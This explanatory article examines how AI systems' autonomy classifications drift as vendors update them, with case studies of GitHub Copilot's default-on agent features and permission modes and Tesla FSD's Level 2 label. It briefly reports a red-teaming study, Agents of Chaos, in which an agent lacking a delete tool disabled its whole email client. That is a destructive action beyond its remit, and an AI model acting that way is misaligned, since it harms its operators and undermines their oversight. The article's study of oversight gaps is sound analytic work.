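# When AI vendors understate what their systems can do, and when updates add autonomy: cases and methods of verification

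## What an autonomy classification says about an AI system

Organisations that adopt an AI system usually classify it first, as an "assistant", "decision support", an "agent", or a number on a scale. This classification determines which safeguards the system needs. An autonomy classification sorts systems by how much they do without a person. It usually starts from the vendor's description, and the system can keep changing after the organisation has recorded its classification.

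In a hypothetical case, a company approves a writing assistant in 2025. The software suggests wording in a document, the employee accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the company records it on the approval form as "assistant, takes no action". By 2026, the vendor's updates have enabled the product to send email from the employee's account and edit files on the shared drive, under the same name and contract. Nobody at the company has reapproved the product or updated the form.

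### Capability, autonomy and operating authority

Capability is what a system can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, whether or not anyone allows it to. The writing assistant's capability may not have changed at all in that year. A model that wrote good paragraphs in 2025 could probably have composed an email and picked the recipient if the vendor had connected it to a mail server. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. An assistant that shows a finished email and waits for a click has less autonomy than one that answers routine messages overnight. Operating authority is the set of actions a system can carry out in a given deployment, with the access it has there, without a person's approval. Sending email is outside the assistant's authority, however well it writes, until an administrator removes the requirement for a click on every email.

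A company can limit a very capable model to making suggestions while letting a weak model that mixes up file names edit every folder on the shared drive. The weak model is then the more dangerous of the two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly separates autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools, where an agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions in some environment. The paper's calculator agent can only do arithmetic, but it runs in the background all day without supervision. It therefore has more autonomy, though far less reach, than an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

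Real systems can also combine broad access with little autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents. The agents were built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, memory and scheduled tasks. They had email accounts and unrestricted use of the command line on their own virtual machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and they could rewrite their own instruction files. The paper rates their autonomy at 2 on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). They rarely started work unprompted and kept requesting detailed instructions, including one agent whose operator had told it to act by itself. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of that passivity. The agents' access still mattered, because one that had no tool for deleting a confidential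 email disabled its entire email client. A reviewer who saw only the rating of 2 would have had no reason to ask about command-line access.

Security practitioners divide the problem similarly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a security organisation's list of risks in language-model applications, traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In the writing assistant, these would be a send function that a drafting tool never needed, an account that can reach every folder, and a missing confirmation step, and changing the model would fix none of them.

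### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so they base their five levels on what the user still has to do. To show that the levels do not depend on the model, they follow one request through all five while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

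| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do | Products that Feng and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests search terms and summarises a report on demand | Plans the work; invokes the agent or approves before it acts | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the tasks | Edits the plan; takes over the agent's work at any point | OpenAI Operator |
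| L3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and checks sources and priorities with the user | Comments, pauses, requests changes; may have no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or refuses; sets beforehand what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | Turns the request into a finished report, with code and figures | Reads the activity log; presses an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

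The products' positions on the scale are based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, and several have surely changed since. The scale resembles the older levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers have used for years.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a higher level does not imply a better model, and a developer can move a product up a level by removing an approval prompt. Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that earns revenue by itself and an L4 agent that needs only a simple click from its user to do the same. They also list "rubber stamping", approval by a user who has stopped paying attention, among the unsolved problems of L4.

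A product can also operate at several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most cover a range. ChatGPT Agent uses a single interface for everything from answering questions (L1) to acting on websites (L4), and users may not anticipate which requests will set off real actions. If a form has only one box for the level, the reviewer has to pick one number from that range, and even the lowest is accurate for some uses of the product.

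### Scoring capability and permission separately

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores in place of one, for capability and for allowed autonomy. Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at ExxonMobil, which reviews many of its own AI projects. Their capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Their autonomy scale runs from A1 to A5, with the levels nicknamed for the person's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

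A reviewer first rates the system's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. The reviewer then considers the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable for them, and chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated C4 because it can take a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", diagnose the cause and start the repair job. But it runs at A3, with a person approving the consequential repairs, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data systems downstream. The other helps engineers who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year to review. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because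 wrongly sized equipment is hard to correct once it is down a well.

On a single scale these two systems would appear as a 3 and a 2, and a reader would take the data-repair system for a mid-range tool. A single number hides the gap between a system's scores, which measures how much more autonomous the system could become if someone loosened its controls, with no new model and perhaps no new purchase. That gap is probably the most useful figure on the form for anyone worried about later updates.

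The data-repair system also shows how a vendor could understate a product while describing every part of it truthfully. Each of its component agents rates only C3, but the whole system rates C4 because of how a supervising agent chains them together. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers should rate the assembled system.

This evidence comes from two deployments inside one company, and the people who devised the scales also did the ratings. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work how much ratings vary between reviewers. They show that an organisation can run such a scheme, but not whether two organisations would give the same system the same pair of scores.

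Other work also supports this separation. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its setting. For example, permission to work unsupervised in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also rates autonomy on a separate axis, but then combines it with capability into a single access tier. Delegated authority over external actions pushes a system towards a stricter tier even where its capability scores alone would not. A single tier is easier to apply, but it doesn't show the gap between capability and autonomy.

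### What depends on the classification, and who assigns it

In practice, a system's classification determines how much work is required before people can use it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into tiers and assigns controls to each. The low tier requires documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The middle tier adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Top-tier systems require outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need approval from the company's board.

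Autonomy is only one input to the tier. Liu and colleagues also score twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of systems the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, whatever its average. The decision-support tool in their example operates at L1 or L2 and averages only 1.42, but it is in the top tier because some such tools handle regulated data. A company that classified the tool by autonomy alone would have given it the lightest controls.

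The EU AI Act, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, sorts AI systems into four risk tiers and sets binding obligations for the high-risk ones. Many legal classifications depend on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its manufacturer states for it, so the vendor's wording can affect how the product is classified.

The vendor therefore often supplies the first classification, using terms that aren't standardised. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines agents by whether they complete tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them by whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Public documentation does little to clarify these classifications. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to complete for their 30 agents, and only four agents came with a safety report on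 the agent itself rather than the underlying model. They read public documents and ran no tests, so an empty entry may mean that an evaluation exists but wasn't published.

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, can replace the vendor's category with its own, as ExxonMobil does. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI addresses organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* reports that the framework advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. Regulators also assign categories, or write the rules vendors use to assign them.

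Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The outside body runs its own tests and, if they support the case, issues a certificate for that level.

### How a classification goes wrong

Some classifications are wrong from the start. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments but, apparently by mistake, give them a 1 for action authority, the score for "read-only or advisory" systems in their own rubric. The score for "full transaction execution authority" is 3, which would have moved these agents from the middle tier to the top. The scores are illustrative and do not assess any real product. Still, if Liu and colleagues can misapply their own rubric, a busy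 procurement team can too. Such an error produces an understatement, which is a description that places a system's capability, autonomy or authority below its actual level, whether or not anyone intended it.

An update can also make a correct classification out of date, as happened to the writing assistant. Drift is a change in a system's operating authority after someone has classified it, without a new decision to deploy it. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would lapse when this happens, because each covers one technical specification and one environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database could void a certificate, and so could moving the system from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. Liu and colleagues likewise tell users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools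 or deployment context change. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the change, and Liu and colleagues concede that their framework gives a static snapshot that may not capture drift between assessments.

The deployer's own configuration can also make a label wrong, even if the vendor wrote it in good faith. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues rate it L1 to L3 while the customer is building, and the agent's actions require approval by default. But if the customer sets an agent to start automatically, for instance when a record changes, it can run in the background without approval, at L5. Staufer and colleagues found the same jump on other business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx. The vendor cannot foresee every use of its platform, and customers have no way to inspect the model. If two companies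 buy the writing assistant and only one leaves the confirmation click on, no single level on the vendor's website can be right for both. If a company switches the click off after the assistant has been approved, without a new decision to deploy, drift has occurred even though the vendor changed nothing.

A classification can become outdated even when the software and its settings stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent tested and authorised for ordinary markets. A severe disruption then breaks the assumptions behind the test, so the grounds for the agent's operating authority no longer hold, even though that authority, the model, the tools and the credentials are unchanged. Shajari's remedy is software that reduces the agent's authority in such conditions, for example by limiting it to recommendations.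 The tests so far cover only trading, with a simulated broker.

Vendors also sometimes claim more autonomy for a product than it has, and a deployer can make the same mistake by relying on a feature list. OpenClaw came with two mechanisms for acting unprompted, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues ran hardly used them. Writing "fully autonomous" on the approval form would have overstated these agents' autonomy, but the safeguards that go with that label would still have suited them because they had unrestricted use of a command line.

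## GitHub Copilot: from code completion to agents switched on by default

GitHub Copilot has changed in much the same way as the hypothetical writing assistant, and GitHub has announced most of the changes. GitHub is a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, and Copilot is its AI coding assistant. In 2021 Copilot suggested the next few lines of a program. By late 2026 a developer could give it a task and come back to a finished set of code changes, and GitHub had revised its default settings so that companies get new models and features unless an administrator opts out.

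The table lists the main steps. Its last column applies Feng and colleagues' five user roles to GitHub's descriptions. GitHub publishes no such ratings.

| Date | What changed | Who had to act | Role that fits the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Copilot suggests code as the developer types | The developer, who accepts or ignores each suggestion | L1, operator |
| February to April 2025 | Agent mode carries out multi-step tasks in the editor | The developer, who starts it; administrators had no policy for it | L2, collaborator, or L3, consultant |
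| September 2025 | A coding agent, later called the cloud agent, works alone on an assigned task | The developer, who assigns the task and reviews the result | L4, approver |
| November 2025 | Administrators get a policy for agent mode, already set to Enabled | An administrator, to turn agent mode off | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | Autopilot lets an agent work in the editor without approval at every step | Probably the developer, who selects it | L4, approver, or L5, observer |
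| 26 August 2026 | Models that nobody has configured follow a default, initially Enabled | An administrator, to keep them off | Unchanged |
| 28 September 2026 at the earliest | Web and mobile chat merge with the cloud agent under one policy | An administrator, to opt out of both | L1 to L4 |
| 22 October 2026 | Features that nobody has configured follow a default, initially Enabled | An administrator, to keep them off | Depends on the feature |
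| 26 October 2026 | A model can approve actions that it classes as clearly safe | The developer, who selects this mode | L4, approver |

### From suggestions to assigned tasks

HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* dates Copilot to June 2021. Windows Central's *GitHub Copilot unlocks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in VS Code and other coding platforms* describes how its code completion works: Copilot reads what the developer is writing and suggests the next line or a whole function. Nothing enters the program until the developer accepts it, so a company that wrote "assistant, takes no action" on its approval form in 2021 was right.

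Agent mode takes an instruction instead, such as a request to fix a failing test. It reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. *Varför team snabbt byter till GitHub Copilot Agentic AI*, a blog post by the software vendor ClickUp, dates the preview to February 2025 and the release to all users to April, although it treats agent mode and the later coding agent as one product. The developer can watch agent mode in the editor and take over at any point, which fits L2. A developer who only comments on the results is closer to L3.

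The coding agent needs less attention. A developer assigns it an "issue", GitHub's term for a written task or bug report. According to ClickUp, the agent then sets up its own development environment, finds the relevant files, and writes and tests a change. It submits the change as a draft pull request, which people can review before anyone merges it into the main code. The agent can write only to new branches, which are separate lines of work, and a person has to approve the pull request before the project's automated build and release steps run. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension* records that GitHub made this agent available to all paying subscribers in 2025. The agent fits L4 because it works alone until it needs a sign-off.

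Copilot's command-line version changed even faster. It entered public preview in September 2025 and became generally available in February 2026. GitHub (2026) wrote that it had by then grown from "a terminal assistant into a full agentic development environment". By GitHub's account, a company that recorded it as a "terminal assistant" in September would have had an outdated description within five months.

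GitHub announced some of the later steps in single lines of long release notes. In May, GitHub (2026) reported that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, had moved to weekly releases and that agents could now read from and write to any open terminal. A terminal is a window for typing commands, and a developer may have one open that is logged in to a company server. The agent can then run commands on that server, subject to whatever approvals the session requires. This requires no new model or contract, so a reviewer would have had to read the release notes every week to catch the change.

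### Agent mode arrived before the policy for it

In November 2025 GitHub gave administrators a policy for turning agent mode in the editor on or off. Until then agent mode had been on for all users. If ClickUp's dates are right, companies had gone about seven months without a central way to turn it off. GitHub set the new policy to Enabled by default, to "prevent disruption" for developers already using agent mode.

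This reasoning is sensible but incomplete. Switching off a tool that people rely on disrupts their work, but the settings page now showed "Enabled" both at companies that had reviewed and approved agent mode and at companies where nobody had discussed it. An auditor who looked at the page a year later could not tell whether a company had approved agent mode.

GitHub treated untouched settings quite differently in another notice that month. An enterprise account on GitHub can contain several organisations, such as a company's departments, each with its own owners. A bug had occasionally let organisations turn on Copilot features when the enterprise policy above them was still marked Unconfigured. GitHub fixed this by treating Unconfigured as Disabled for those organisations, to keep features restricted until an enterprise administrator enabled them or delegated the choice. Again to avoid disruption,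 GitHub left features on where organisations had already enabled them through the bug, even though the enterprise administrator had never allowed them.

### New models on by default

Copilot lets developers choose between models from several AI companies. On the Business and Enterprise plans, an administrator used to have to turn on each new model. In July 2026, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* that generally available models (those that have left preview) would now be on unless an administrator chose otherwise. GitHub said it made the change so that users would get the latest models without waiting for an administrator.

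Administrators had 28 days to set the new policy before it took effect on 26 August. They could turn default enablement off with a single control, or leave it on and disable particular models. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists models that the default never turns on, including preview models, open-weight models (published for anyone to run) such as DeepSeek, and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Claude Fable 5. Companies that restrict Copilot to models meeting certain data-location or US government security rules keep those restrictions.

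Enforcement began on the announced date and reached enterprises at different times up to 1 September, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*. *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), a guide for administrators from the technology site Digital Matters, reports that the policy has since turned on Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for organisations that never changed it.

A new model may change what Copilot can do, but it does not by itself give Copilot more operating authority, because the tools and approval prompts stay the same. A company that tested Copilot with one model has learned little about how another will use the same tools. Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched in autumn 2026, automatically assigns each request to one or more models. Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* reports that Fusion uses only models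 that the organisation's policies allow. With the default on, those can include models that neither an administrator nor a developer selected.

### One policy for chat and the cloud agent

On 28 August GitHub (2026) announced that, "no earlier than" 28 September, it would merge Copilot Chat on its website, Copilot Chat in its mobile app, and the cloud agent into one product. The merged product would be on by default, and one policy would replace the separate ones. GitHub said its aim was a strong and consistent experience. It asked administrators to check the new policy before 28 September.

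Under the separate policies, a company could let its developers use chat on the website while keeping the cloud agent off. GitHub's announcement describes no such option for the merged product. An administrator who opts out removes Copilot from both the website and the mobile app, so a company that had allowed only chat there has to accept the agent or lose chat. The announcement does not cover Chat inside code editors, so the company could presumably move its developers there.

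GitHub does not say what happens if a company that has enabled only chat does nothing. The merged product is on by default, and GitHub told customers that they don't need to change anything to keep Copilot available, so the agent probably comes on along with the chat. This would be drift in the strict sense, because the company had reviewed chat and had, perhaps deliberately, kept the agent out. The remaining safeguards limit the damage, since somebody still has to review the agent's draft and one mistaken setting does not put unreviewed code into a product.

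The merger also extended how long GitHub keeps chat data, from 28 days to the life of the account, to match the cloud agent. A company whose approval relied on the shorter period would also need to review its approval.

The launch seems to have gone ahead. In an undated changelog entry, GitHub describes Copilot as "now one connected experience in the cloud", in which people can start a cloud task from the website, the mobile app, the command line or an editor.

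### The October default for unconfigured features

On 24 September, GitHub announced that it would extend the approach it had taken with models to Copilot's features, again giving administrators 28 days' notice. From 22 October, any generally available feature that nobody had configured would follow a global default. According to Digital Matters, "Enabled" makes current and future features available, "Disabled" keeps them off until an administrator approves them, and "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to each organisation's owners. The global default starts at "Enabled", so a company that did nothing would get the features.

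The default covers a general list of features and client programs, as well as two policies that GitHub names separately. One is for Copilot code review, in which Copilot comments on proposed changes. The other is for MCP servers, which are programs that give AI models access to outside tools or data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Once a developer connects one, the agent can use it during its work, for example to query a customer database or open tickets in a ticketing system.

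*GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a post by Convective, a consultancy that sets up such tools for clients, calls the MCP policy the most far-reaching setting and advises companies never to leave it to a default. This is good advice, although enabling the policy only allows developers to connect Copilot to servers. How much authority the agent gains depends on what each server can do and whose credentials it uses, and the "Enabled" setting doesn't show an administrator either of these.

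There are several exceptions:

- Preview features stay off until someone opts in, and any choice made during the preview carries over when the feature becomes generally available.
- Features that an administrator has explicitly enabled or disabled keep that setting.
- The default does not touch the two policies that restrict Copilot to models meeting data-location or US government security rules.
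- It also leaves alone the setting that stores local sessions in the cloud.

Before the deadline, GitHub put a banner on the settings page showing how many policies were unconfigured. According to Digital Matters, neither the changelog nor the documentation listed every feature on the general list. Administrators therefore had to go through the settings page to find out which policies the banner counted.

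The change very probably began on 22 October, the day GitHub had announced. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot's defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026), published early that day, described the date as the start of a gradual change and noted that GitHub's documentation still listed the policy as inactive. However, GitHub (2026) lists a changelog entry dated 22 October, "Global default for Copilot features generally available", among the related posts under a later announcement. This is good evidence that the policy launched, but it does not show when it reached any particular company. An administrator can find that out only by checking the account's settings, ideally against a copy saved before the change.

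### Why "unconfigured" is not a decision

An unconfigured setting shows only that nobody has chosen a value for it. The administrator may never have seen it, or may have seen that the feature was off and left it alone because they wanted it off. Under GitHub's November 2025 rule, an unconfigured enterprise policy already kept organisations from using the feature, so it was reasonable to think that clicking Disabled was unnecessary. When GitHub changed the effect of "unconfigured" less than a year later, it kept its promise to preserve explicit choices, but administrators who had left the setting alone to keep the feature off got the opposite of what they wanted.

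Customers cannot choose a setting for a new product before it is released. GitHub's documentation states that a new model counts as unconfigured at release, and under the October policy a new feature can likewise be switched on before anyone at the customer's company has heard of it.

In a smaller change, GitHub announced in August that the default depth of Copilot's code reviews would go from "Lite" to "Balanced" on 28 September. Teams already on Lite by default had to select it explicitly to keep it. Hyrax, a software vendor, argues on its blog that most organisations had never touched the setting because they had no reason to confirm a default. This is plausible, though Hyrax gives no count. For teams that missed the change, the only consequence was a larger bill, since a deeper review uses more of the credits that customers pay for.

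GitHub seems to see the difficulty. When it began enforcing the model default, it said it was considering a version in which every policy would reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one".

GitHub's approach has some merit. Administrators who must approve every model and feature by hand will fall behind, particularly with weekly releases, and their developers may turn to tools that the company doesn't control at all. The opt-out for features is also strong, because selecting Disabled once covers future features as well as present ones. And when nobody has reviewed a feature, leaving it off is no more a deliberate decision than letting it come on.

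If nobody reviews a new feature and it stays off, Copilot keeps the operating authority that the company last reviewed, and a developer who wants the feature will probably ask for it. If the feature comes on instead, Copilot's authority may grow without giving anyone a reason to complain. Even a company that deliberately chooses Enabled is approving features that GitHub has not built yet. This hardly matters for a feature that only changes how Copilot displays suggestions, but a company would want to decide separately on MCP connections and make a named person responsible for that decision.

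### Controls that stop applying

GitHub's default changes left explicit choices in place. A Microsoft notice from August 2026 concerns a harder case, in which an update stopped an administrator's earlier choice from working. The update affected Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for office work, in the Microsoft 365 mobile app. Copilot Chat is a separate product from GitHub Copilot.

Two controls had been able to block Copilot Chat in that app: a policy in Intune, Microsoft's software for managing company devices, and a privacy control called "Analyze content". On 14 August, Microsoft (2026) announced that neither would restrict Copilot Chat there any longer. It called them legacy controls that existed only on mobile, and said removing them would make access consistent across phones, the web and desktop computers. The change was on by default and required no action from administrators. Microsoft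 planned to begin the rollout in mid-August and finish by late September, so some customers may have had almost no notice.

The effect was limited because only people already allowed to use Copilot Chat elsewhere regained it on their phones, and the notice describes no new actions that Copilot can take. But a company may have blocked the app on purpose, for instance because employees use personal phones. If it recorded the app as "blocked on mobile by Intune policy", that record is now wrong. The administrator's setting may look the same, so a company that only compares its settings before and after the update could miss the change. To detect it, the company would have to try opening Copilot Chat on a managed phone.

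A control can also fail to cover a new part of a product from the start. Content exclusions let a company keep Copilot away from certain files, such as those with sensitive code. In early September GitHub (2026) announced that these exclusions now applied in the Copilot app and the command-line version, which implies that they had not applied there before. The command-line version had been generally available since February, so for about six months a developer's command-line agent could have read files that the company had correctly configured Copilot to exclude.

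### Who approves the agent's actions

The changes described so far affect which features a company has. GitHub and Microsoft have also changed how often a person must approve an agent's actions.

In June 2026, Version 1.124 of VS Code enabled Autopilot by default for all users, Techzine reported. Autopilot is a permission mode that lets an agent run tools and change files without asking at every step. "Enabled by default" could mean that every new session starts in Autopilot, or only that every user can now select it. Techzine does not say which mode a new session starts in, but the second reading is more likely because it describes a separate setting in which each user chooses a default permission mode, and another that lets an organisation control automatic approval. The permission menu that GitHub described in October also supports this reading, since it offers manual approval alongside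 more permissive modes.

Either reading matters for an approval form. If sessions start in Autopilot, the update has removed an approval gate for everyone. If developers only have the option to use Autopilot, each of them can remove the gate, and the form should record this unless the organisation has blocked the mode. In an optional advanced version, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the task is finished. It stops after at most three rounds, so the agent cannot continue indefinitely.

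Assisted permissions, which GitHub released on 26 October, let a language model approve some of Copilot's actions instead of the developer. Before Copilot runs a command, opens a web address or uses a location in the file system, the model evaluates the request. If the model classes it as clearly safe, Copilot proceeds. Otherwise, Copilot has to wait for the developer. Developers have to select this mode themselves unless an enterprise administrator has made it the default for new sessions. Administrators can also block it, or leave it available and block the mode that allows everything. If the chosen default is unavailable, the session starts with manual approval.

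This mode roughly fits L4, except that a model rather than the user decides case by case what needs approval. A company that adopts it can no longer truthfully write "a person approves every command" on its form.

The mode may still be safer in practice. A developer who sees fifty requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them, but may read them if there are fewer. Whether the mode is safer depends on how often the model lets a harmful command through and on whether developers do pay more attention. GitHub's announcement has no figures on either. Companies that adopt the mode could measure how often harmful commands get through by testing the model on a set of known harmful and harmless commands.

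In late October GitHub also began a public preview in which software can use Copilot with no person signed in. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi* explains that an automated service can send requests on an organisation's behalf, under its own identity. Someone has to set this up deliberately by configuring an app, installing it in the organisation and granting it permission to send requests. The permission is labelled read-only, but the app can still run up costs for the organisation. A service that runs this way with no approval step would be at L5, and a reviewer could not tell that from the permission's name.

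The merge is the last approval step for code. Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026) interviews Marcelo Oliveira, a vice-president at GitHub, about a Copilot agent that repairs security flaws. He said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that "customers decide what gets merged". The earlier version of the tool only suggested fixes, while the new agent also re-runs the security checks and the project's own tests on its repairs.

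Human approval of a merge is a meaningful check only if someone has time to review the pull request. According to GitHub's annual figures, reported by Free Press Journal, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents are also taking over some of the work before a merge. GitHub's Agent Merge, in preview since September, resolves reviewers' comments to get a pull request ready. Help Net Security asked Oliveira what a security chief should do if an agent can open 2,000 pull requests overnight. He said customers can group the fixes and set the pace, and should expand only once they see high-risk exposure fall without an unacceptable number of new faults.

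## Tesla's driving software: a Level 2 label across years of updates

Tesla has sold a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016 and has added to it through software updates. By 2026 it could steer, brake, turn and change lanes on city streets. Tesla classifies its driving features as Level 2 in the letters and filings that regulators have released. Level 2 also covers systems that only keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Unlike a developer, who can review Copilot's code before it goes into a product, a Tesla driver has to catch the software's mistakes while the car is moving.

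### How J3016 sets a level

The levels and their names in the table come from a standard published by the engineering body SAE International, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The descriptions of Levels 0 to 2 follow EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, and the descriptions of what the person does at Levels 3 to 5 follow Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*.

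| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns or intervenes briefly, if at all | Steers, accelerates and brakes |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Controls steering and speed together | Watches the road and intervenes at once when needed |
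| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for | Drives if prompted, to keep the car safe |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving in those conditions and keeps the car safe by itself | Drives if prompted, but only to reach the destination |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The main dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. According to slides from SAE International, the driver's work at Level 2 includes spotting hazards and supervising the automation. From Level 3 up, the system does this itself while it is engaged.

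SAE International assigns these roles according to the system's design, regardless of what the driver or the software actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly, a car that drives for hours without help stays at Level 2 if its maker designed the feature for a driver who watches the road. A prototype that drives poorly can be at Level 4, even with a safety driver behind the wheel, if its maker intends the finished version to run without a driver. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) quotes the standard, under which the level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent" in test vehicles as well as cars already on sale.

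The manufacturer usually knows a system's design intent best. In 2016, US federal policy made manufacturers responsible for determining their own systems' levels, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, would review the levels and advise manufacturers if it disagreed. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* sets out a method that outside classifiers can use to assign levels, but the method still requires the manufacturer's description of how to use each feature properly. A carmaker's account of the driver's role can therefore determine a feature's level, much as a stated medical purpose can determine how regulators classify clinical software.

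### What Level 2 spared Tesla in California

Companies such as Waymo, Cruise and Zoox followed California's special rules for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). They used professionally trained test drivers and gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reports of crashes and "disengagements", moments when the system fails or a person has to take over. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) adds that companies must report crashes even when a person is driving, and that both sets of reports are public.

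The Level 2 label kept Tesla outside these rules. In late 2020 it began letting employees and some customers try a beta version of FSD's "City Streets" feature, which drives through junctions and ordinary urban traffic. Yet it reported no disengagements to California for that year, on the grounds that it "did not test any vehicles on public roads in California in autonomous mode". The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* quotes this filing alongside Tesla's letters about the pilot.

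Tesla did collect similar information for its own use. According to an official's notes from a March 2021 meeting, which the California DMV (2021) later released, Tesla tracked the feature's failures and deactivations and labelled video of them to improve the software. CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software at Tesla, called these events "disengagements", California's term for events that permit holders must report. At the time, the pilot had 824 vehicles, 71 of them belonging to non-employees. Tesla planned to roughly double the number within days and to vet new participants using driving data collected for insurance.

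The DMV held several demonstrations of the beta and consulted experts at UC Berkeley before concluding that it was a Level 2 system, according to TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. But Steven Shladover, an engineer in the Berkeley group, told the Los Angeles Times that the group's advice had been purely technical. In his view, Tesla had made clear that its "design intent" was autonomous driving.

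The wording of the rules allows this disagreement. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, in a version that cites the 2021 edition of J3016, covers test vehicles with technology that makes them capable of operating at Levels 3 to 5. It excludes driver assistance that cannot drive for a sustained period without a person's constant control or active monitoring. If "capable" refers to what a car can do today, an unreliable beta is exempt because it is unreliable, while a company with a better prototype has more obligations. If J3016's principle of design intent applies, the beta's faults are irrelevant and the DMV has to determine what Tesla intended to build.

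Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in automated-vehicle law, argues in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the rules necessarily cover unfinished automated systems that use human drivers for safety during road tests. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules for testing with a driver by citing the driver's presence.

In January 2022, DMV director Steve Gordon told a state senator that the rules did not cover FSD because it required a human operator, but that the agency would "revisit" its position. Nearly four years later, the DMV still described FSD as driver assistance.

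### Tesla's letters and Musk's promises

Tesla made modest claims about the beta in its letters to the DMV. In November 2020, it wrote that the software could not recognise or respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles, road debris, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes the list. In December 2020, Tesla told the DMV that none of its features, alone or together, made its cars autonomous.

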